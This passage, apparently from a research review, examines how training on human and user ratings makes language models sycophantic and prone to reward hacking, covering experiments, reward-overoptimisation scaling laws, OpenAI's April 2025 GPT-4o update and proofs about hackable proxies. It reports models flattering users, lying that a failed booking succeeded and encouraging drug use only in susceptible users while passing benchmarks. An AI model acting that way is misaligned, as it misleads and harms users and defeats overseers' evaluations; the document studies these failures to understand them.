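The rates leave out the many responses that took no clear position. A typical model took a position on about 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed roughly 10% of the full set, which is still a lot but much less than half.

#### Rated higher, with worse effects

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects. In studies 2a and 2b, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum, whose users had sided against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In study 3, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

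| | Study 2a (804 people) | Study 2b (801 people) | Study 3 (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Would return to the adviser | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

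People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In their letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply and 50% after a sycophantic one. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more, and often described them as "objective" or "fair". A warm, human-sounding style did not significantly change people's judgements of the conflict, so the content of the reply seems to have mattered more than its friendliness.

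The vignettes give the clearest evidence that these ratings mislead, because outsiders had already judged that the user was in the wrong. The live chats are more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody heard the other side of those conflicts and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and people who don't intend to apologise then sometimes do so days later.

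Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They say they considered a neutral condition, but that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

A rater comparing these replies for a developer wouldn't learn any of this, and the person who didn't get an apology gives no rating. The only information the reward model would get is that the endorsement scored about half a point to a point higher.

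#### The exchange in *Science*

In a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments established a causal link but questioned the human comparison. Meng argued that online comments may not reflect how people advise each other in real life, where humans flatter too. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's worry that reducing sycophancy "could also diminish the perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption".

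In their response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is right, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect that kind of neutrality, and judgements from paid crowdworkers gave similar results. They consider it an open question whether friends would side with the user as often as the models do.

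Meng's objection is reasonable, but it applies to the 49% figure, not to the experiments. The experiments assigned people at random to one reply or the other, so the results don't depend on how often humans flatter.

### Liking now and wellbeing later

One conversation can't show whether people will keep liking a model or whether it benefits them. Two randomised studies followed people for several weeks to find out.

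In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding a pattern associated with seeking a relationship to its internal activations, or subtracting it from them. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal. After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100.

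In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. They are right about the size of the preference, but a developer who waited until the twentieth session would still have chosen the warm versions.

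Using the warm versions for a month had no detectable effect on people's wellbeing compared with using the cold versions. The difference in emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05). For loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). The early ratings favoured warmth, but on average it had no detectable benefit or harm on these measures.

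Attachment is more worrying. People were sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, by 6 points on average, and the difference grew over the month even as those versions' appeal faded. Across all versions, 23% of people came to miss the model more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. They interpret it as a sign that dependency is forming, though a few weeks of mild sadness at the end of a study falls short of addiction.

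People didn't find the warm versions more helpful, in the first session or later (an average difference of 0.2 points). A developer would have selected for warmth by asking which model was more engaging, but not by asking which was more helpful.

Asking about helpfulness gives less protection against a model that agrees with everything. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. They consistently rated the sycophantic conversations more helpful than the others and felt better after them.

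On measures taken outside the conversations, they did no better than people who used the neutral chatbot. They felt no more understood by other people and showed no more intellectual humility. They spent as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

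Ibrahim and colleagues' study had the neutral condition that Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked, and its results are milder. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured a different outcome, willingness to apologise, so both results could be right. But the milder result makes it more plausible that criticism produced part of the effect they reported in *Science*.

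Asking raters a more specific question could also show where pleasantness and usefulness differ. In another of their experiments, people rated the sycophantic chatbot much higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. When 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging styles and chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

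Collecting ratings later, once people know how things turned out, would supply some of the missing information. But using a model can also change what people want from it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with the warm versions raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 6 points compared with the cold ones. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the shift may not have lasted. If it does last, a rating given after a month reflects the model's effects as well as the rater's original preferences, and a high score could mean either that the model served the person well or that the person had got used to it.

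## What happens when a model is optimised hard against the ratings?

Raters in most datasets only slightly favour responses that agree with the user, but a model trained on their choices can end up agreeing far more often than before. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. Their result applies to any behaviour a response can show, including length, lists and a confident tone.

### How a small preference grows

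The result concerns the policy that exactly maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. As before, that policy weights each response of the starting policy $\pi_0$ by $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure. Let $g$ be 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. For a given prompt, training changes the behaviour's frequency by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

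The denominator is always positive, so training makes the behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour's covariance with $e^{\beta r}$ under the starting policy is positive. This means that responses that show the behaviour have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than responses that don't.

Suppose a user states a false belief, every response either agrees with it or corrects it, and 60% of raters prefer agreement. The Bradley-Terry model turns that split into a reward gap of $\ln(60/40) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by $1.5^\beta$, which is about 7.6 when $\beta$ is 5. A policy that agreed 30% of the time before training agrees about 76% of the time afterwards, although 40% of raters preferred the correction.

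The table gives the rate of agreement after training for three starting rates.

| Before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 5% | 7% | 29% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.75% | 5.5% |

If a policy almost never agreed at the start, its rate of agreement rises more than sevenfold at $\beta = 5$ but stays below 1%, so the absolute change is small. Shapira and colleagues' formula for the change contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting rate. This factor is close to zero when the policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour.

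Weak preferences can therefore coexist with strong drift. The 60/40 split is close to the 59% that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A preference of that size would more than double the agreement rate of a model that started at 30%, but would have no noticeable effect on a model that reliably corrected people. The 52% found in Community Alignment would raise the first model's rate only from 30% to 39%.

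A low starting rate of agreement makes little difference once the optimisation pressure is high enough. InstructGPT's KL coefficient corresponds to a $\beta$ of 50, and $1.5^{50}$ is over 600 million. At the theoretical optimum, a model that began by agreeing in one of every thousand responses would agree almost every time. A real training run can stop long before that point, so the formula predicts the direction of the drift better than its size.

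### What an average preference hides

Preferences that cancel out across prompts can still change the model. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 on half of the prompts and correction 60 to 40 on the rest, so they have no preference overall. A policy that starts by agreeing 30% of the time on every prompt moves to 76% where raters favour agreement and 5% where they favour correction, at $\beta = 5$. Its overall rate rises to 41%. (Had it started at 70%, its overall rate would have fallen to 59%.)

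The average reward for a type of response can also fail to predict whether training makes it more common. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is such crude flattery that it loses 99% of the time. That tenth response pulls the average reward for agreeing below the average for correcting. Training at $\beta = 5$ still raises agreement from 30% to about 75%, because the policy drops the crude flattery and produces the other agreeing responses more often.

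Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward determines the direction of the drift only when optimisation pressure is weak. Under stronger pressure, the highest-scoring responses count for more, and the direction can reverse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the reward is positively correlated with how acceptable a response is under the starting policy, but strong optimisation shifts the model towards a rare, poor response that scores well on an irrelevant feature. A developer who tested that reward model only on typical responses would see little sign of the problem.

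Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, so the size of the reward gap has no effect. The frequency of a behaviour $g$ changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the starting policy $\pi_0$'s responses that score no higher than the given response. If every agreeing response outscored every correction, however slightly, best-of-4 would return an agreeing response whenever at least one of the four samples agreed. For a policy that agrees 30% of the time, that is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. In practice, the scores of agreeing responses and corrections overlap, so agreement usually rises more slowly.

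### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used quiz questions where the user either added a tentative answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Three public reward models then scored the responses. All three were trained on human comparisons, and they ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

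Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but optimisation acts on each prompt separately. When the researchers applied best-of-$N$ to a different language model, increasing $N$ made the selected responses agree with the user more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

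This result partly follows from the setup, since a reward model that scores agreement more highly will select responses that agree. The more informative finding is that a gap measured on one model's responses predicted the drift in another's. The researchers also found more sycophancy in a model that had gone through RLHF than in its predecessor, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

There are two reasons to treat the 30% to 40% figure with some caution. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in length or warmth, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models might have been responding to style. The user also wasn't always wrong. In one of the paper's prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer, and one of its sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour. If the researchers counted such prompts,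 the figure overstates how often the reward models favoured a falsehood.

In their theory, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited ratings, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They accept that a real reward model's errors could alter the predicted drift. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but they haven't tested it.

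### When the true reward starts to fall

A reward model trained on a limited number of ratings will overrate some responses, and training a language model against it makes those responses more common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of continuing this training. Using human raters would have required a great many ratings, so the researchers replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project.

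The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which stood for the true reward.

At first both scores rose. After a while the gold score peaked and began to fall, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score using $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

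$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already stands for optimisation pressure here.) The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

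The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$, a gold score that peaked at 1,000 responses per prompt would not lose its whole gain until about 50 billion.

Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700 if the formula held that far.

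Gao and colleagues think the fall in true reward comes mainly from responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a proxy that had learned to give longer responses higher scores would keep doing so after the extra words had stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, each point gained on the proxy would still bring half a point of true reward, so the true reward would keep rising.

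Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, because it made the gold score level off sooner without improving it at any given divergence. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

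#### Two gaps between reward and quality

The gold model learned from human ratings, so a falling gold score means that raters would probably like the responses less. For the same reason, the experiment can't detect a bias that the raters share. If people overrate flattery, the gold model will too, and the gold score can rise while quality falls. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this when they list what their set-up leaves out, including labellers who choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted.

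Overoptimisation in this sense is a gap between the reward model and the raters. In their experiment on misleading answers, Wen and colleagues found a separate gap between the ratings and quality. A larger reward model or more ratings would narrow the first gap but might not narrow the second.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of refitting the reward model on new ratings between rounds of training. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same across rounds, the final gold score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single round. Going from 10 rounds to 20 therefore adds only as much as going from one to two.

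New ratings let people penalise a trick the policy has started using, but only if they notice it. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and reward models that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. If raters never open the links in a response, their new ratings won't teach the reward model to penalise broken links.

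#### Later evidence

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-series models, but the same pattern has appeared with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements of the responses replaced the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

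*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern for rewards based on a rubric, a written list of criteria. In a run on medical questions, the score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score on the training reward rose to 72%. On science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Replacing overall ratings with itemised criteria evidently doesn't remove the problem.

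Collecting more comparisons raises the peak gold score, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons ($R^2$ of 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact form is uncertain. Even under the plain logarithm, which predicts larger gains from more data, each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the peak by only a fixed amount.

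The true reward doesn't always peak and then fall. Depending on which responses the proxy overrates, the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overstates every response's reward by the same amount. This proxy still ranks responses correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

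### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train on reactions from ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect and reflect what people do with the product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, so the models learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model, and the most heavily optimised one repeatedly answered gibberish messages with "Bye!" The researchers suggest maximising love reactions only where a separate helpfulness score is also high.

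#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

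OpenAI states several things about the update as plain fact:

- It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
- The usual automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy.
- OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

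The cause is less certain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this made the model overly supportive. The longer account gives a more cautious explanation, which OpenAI calls an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem in combination.

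OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery disappeared. The claim that user ratings contributed therefore rests on the judgement of people with access to the training runs rather than on an experiment. Their judgement still deserves some weight.

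Their explanation is plausible, because a modest change in weights can reverse the direction of training. In an invented example, the main reward scores agreement 0.2 below correction, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.4 above. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the combined gap is −0.08, and training at $\beta = 5$ lowers agreement from 30% to 22%. With 50% of the weight on thumbs, the gap is +0.1, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 41%. Any other change that diluted the main reward would also push towards agreement.

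The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. They measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they relied partly on the same kind of reaction that the new reward had trained the model to produce. If users overrate flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The testers who felt uneasy were applying a different standard, and OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to them more.

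OpenAI promised to include tests for sycophancy in its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with behaviour that people tire of, but less with behaviour they keep liking, such as the warmth that participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial still found more engaging in the twentieth session.

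### Learning which users to flatter

A chatbot can often tell something about the person who will rate it, so training on users' reactions may teach it to treat susceptible users differently, a risk that averages conceal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested for this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training used conversations with the latest version of the model.

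The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which a harmful response could earn a better rating. When every simulated user rated responses in this way, the model learned to take advantage within a few rounds:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful urge | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
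| Advice on a risky choice | The user making that choice and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Sharing the user's opinion | To agree strongly with extreme views |

The simulated user in the booking case couldn't see that anything had gone wrong, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error.

The original model rarely did most of these things, but this doesn't contradict the earlier calculation for a policy that almost never agreed, because the effect compounds when each round starts from the last round's policy. If each round multiplied the odds of a behaviour by 7.6, a rate of 0.1% would rise to 0.75%, 5.5%, 30% and then 77% over four rounds. Williams and colleagues used a different training method, so these figures aren't predictions for their experiment.

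#### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Not everyone in a real therapy-style conversation would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers divided the simulated users for that setting into two groups. Most had background descriptions suggesting that they were independent, and they gave sensible ratings. The others seemed gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement to take drugs.

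The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users and respond appropriately to everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It also learned this when the descriptions left out that those users were gullible.

The covariance result explains why the other 98% gave so little protection. It applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt contained clues about who the user was. For a prompt from a susceptible user, only the reward for responses to similar prompts matters. A developer looking at the average rating of encouraging responses would find that users overwhelmingly disliked them.

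Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the change either, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful responses. With 2% susceptible users, the scores were no different from the original model's. The benchmarks didn't contain the clues that set off the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing in examples from existing safety datasets, did little to reduce the harm, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the models looked safer than they were. The second, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about its bookings and instead nudged users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

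The researchers also had some of the trained models write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is hard to interpret, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its response.

#### How far the result extends

The same training made Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to Llama. But no real people took part. The researchers designed the simulated ratings to reward harm and concede that some of the settings are unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training can lead a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users. It doesn't measure how many real users would rate responses this way, or how easily a model could recognise them from an ordinary conversation instead of a written description.

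Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit. The model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its response, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were an exception because they rated replies in their own conversations, where they could reveal a lot about themselves before rating a reply.

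## Under what conditions does a higher rating mean a better response?

Developers adopted RLHF because it improved their models. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones. It also summarised news articles nearly as well as people did, without further training on news. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3.

Those results show that RLHF raised ratings. To show that it raised quality, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what people like, and Ouyang and colleagues used several. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text, and its scores on standard language benchmarks fell only slightly.

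Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' judgements. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with known answers, because experts can share visitors' tastes. The Search Arena test described earlier is stronger evidence, because users who saw no citations still preferred the version with web search for factual questions. Raters are also sometimes right to prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's raters favoured the more agreeable response by 15 points when users made valid claims about their own actions or work.

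For some tasks, a response is better partly because the person likes it. A limerick mostly succeeds if its reader enjoys it, and so does an evening's chat with a companion app, at least for that evening. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had people score the empathy of responses from 1 to 5. The raters' average scores differed a great deal, but they tended to agree on which of two responses to the same question was more empathetic. Some agreement was likely because the researchers had asked a language model to write one response with empathy and one without. Still, comparisons seem to work well when the target is how a response feels.

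### What a rating has to measure

Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions under which a rating reflects a real preference:

- Raters understand the criterion in the same way.
- Each rater has a view that persists across time and context.
- The question and the interface capture that view without distorting it.

They think many rating tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly when one response is clearly better. They are more doubtful about political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice, where people may form a view only because someone asked for one.

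An unstable preference can still have some value. If someone would choose response A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on this weak preference can be defensible, provided the choice varies because different legitimate considerations come to mind. This defence doesn't apply if the choice depends on the order of the responses or the wording of the question.

The way a question is asked can distort raters' answers even when their views are settled. Psychologists have known since 1971 that people will choose one option over another, yet give the other a higher score when they rate each separately. Two developers using the same raters could therefore train on opposite preferences if one collects choices and the other collects scores.

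A rating can meet all three conditions and still favour the worse response. Someone who firmly believes that there is no gravity on the Space Station can understand that they are being asked which of two answers is correct, accurately report a stable view, and still choose the wrong answer. A fourth condition is therefore that the rater must be able to check whatever makes one response better than the other. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who had three minutes and a long passage, mostly couldn't do this.

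### Quality plus pleasantness

Suppose that a response's rating $R$ is its quality $Q$ plus its pleasantness $S$, all measured in the same points. A developer draws many responses to a prompt and keeps the ones with high ratings. If $Q$ and $S$ follow a joint normal distribution, each extra point of rating brings, on average,

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_S}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_S^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_S}$$

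points of quality. Here $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of quality and pleasantness among the candidate responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Pleasantness accounts for the rest of the point.

If quality and pleasantness are independent and have equal variance, $b$ is one half. If pleasantness has twice the standard deviation of quality and correlates with it at −0.6, then $b = (1 - 1.2)/(1 + 4 - 2.4)$, or about −0.08, and choosing the higher-rated response lowers quality on average. The table shows the expected effect of choosing the highest-rated of 16 responses, with the standard deviation of quality set at 1.

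| Standard deviation of pleasantness | Correlation with quality | Gain in rating | Change in quality | Change in pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.95 | +0.79 | +3.16 |
| 2 | +0.6 | 4.80 | +1.43 | +3.38 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2.85 | −0.22 | +3.07 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.42 | +1.53 | −0.11 |

A developer who saw only the ratings would be happier with the fourth row than with the first.

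The general rule is that selecting for ratings raises quality when $\mathrm{Cov}(Q,R)$ is positive, which means when

$$\sigma_Q + \rho\,\sigma_S > 0$$

Selection can lower quality only if pleasantness varies more than quality does and the two are sufficiently opposed. When pleasantness varies twice as much, the tipping point is a correlation of −0.5. (With a normal distribution, the sign stays the same however hard the developer optimises. With other distributions it can flip, because the covariance that matters is the one with $e^{\beta R}$ from the previous section.)

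All three quantities depend on the candidate responses as well as the raters, so the same people can be good judges in one project and poor ones in another. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions, so its responses differed greatly in quality and even a tired contractor could pick the better one. When nearly every response is competent, $\sigma_Q$ is small and pleasantness decides more of the comparisons. Ratings may therefore become less informative as models improve, even if raters work exactly as before.

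The sum also assumes that raters detect all of a response's quality. If they detect only a fraction $c$ of it, the rating is $cQ + S$ and the condition becomes $c\,\sigma_Q + \rho\,\sigma_S > 0$. With $c = 0.2$ and equal standard deviations, any correlation below −0.2 makes selection harmful. If raters can't detect quality at all, any negative correlation makes it harmful.

A negative correlation between pleasantness ratings and response quality usually results from the user's situation. For example, a kind reply about a user's cover letter is also accurate if the letter is fine, but if it names the wrong company, the most useful reply is unwelcome news.

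### What the theorems add

The calculation above concerns an average over one set of responses. Several theoretical results ask whether a proxy can be safe more generally.

#### Proxies that are never harmful

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if a change of policy could raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. They prove that if the policy can be any random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

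Ratings count as hackable if some change in policy would raise the average rating but lower the average quality. Avoiding this is a very strict standard. For example, suppose three responses have true quality 0, 1 and 2, and raters score them 0, 1.5 and 2, which is the right order. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both scales. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 1.5 on ratings but 1 on quality. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the rating and lowers the quality, so the ratings are hackable. Training that reached the highest possible rating would still end at the best response.

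Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative, since it considers any change of policy and not only those that training is likely to make. The definition is easier to satisfy when the policies are limited to a fixed list. In their main example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean out of three that are equally important. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no change in its choice of rooms can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Rewarding it only for cleaning the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone then earns a higher reward than cleaning both other rooms.

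They also show that, for a finite list of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by excluding lists where every policy mixes the same two behaviours in different proportions. The result is mildly encouraging for a developer who is choosing among five finished models instead of training against a score. However, it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and human ratings may not be that proxy.

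#### Proxies that leave something out

Skalse and colleagues also describe a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes that matter. Optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low if each attribute has diminishing returns and gaining more of one requires giving up more and more of the others.

In a toy example, a share $a$ of a fixed-length response is reassurance, which raters reward, and the rest is warnings, which they overlook. The response's true value is $\ln a + \ln(1-a)$, so both are needed, and the first small amount of each adds the most value.

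| Share given to reassurance | 20% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −1.8 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −4.6 | −6.9 |

The first increase in reassurance improves the response. After that, each further gain in rating removes more valuable warnings than the last, and the loss in quality has no limit. Real responses don't always follow this pattern, because some attributes that the rating omits don't compete for space with the ones it rewards. Omitting an attribute from the rating does no harm if cutting it from responses wouldn't raise the rating.

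#### Proxies that work under the starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that, in practice, developers choose proxies that correlate with the true reward in the behaviour they have seen. It therefore defines a proxy as something that correlates positively with the true reward under the starting policy. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. The fourth row of the earlier table fails this test because the correlation between rating and quality is about −0.12.

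They then call the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than the starting policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this as an inequality, which in the notation used here is

$$J(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J(\pi_0)$$

where $J$ is the average true reward. A policy that improves only a little isn't hacking the reward on this definition, although Skalse and colleagues might still call the proxy hackable.

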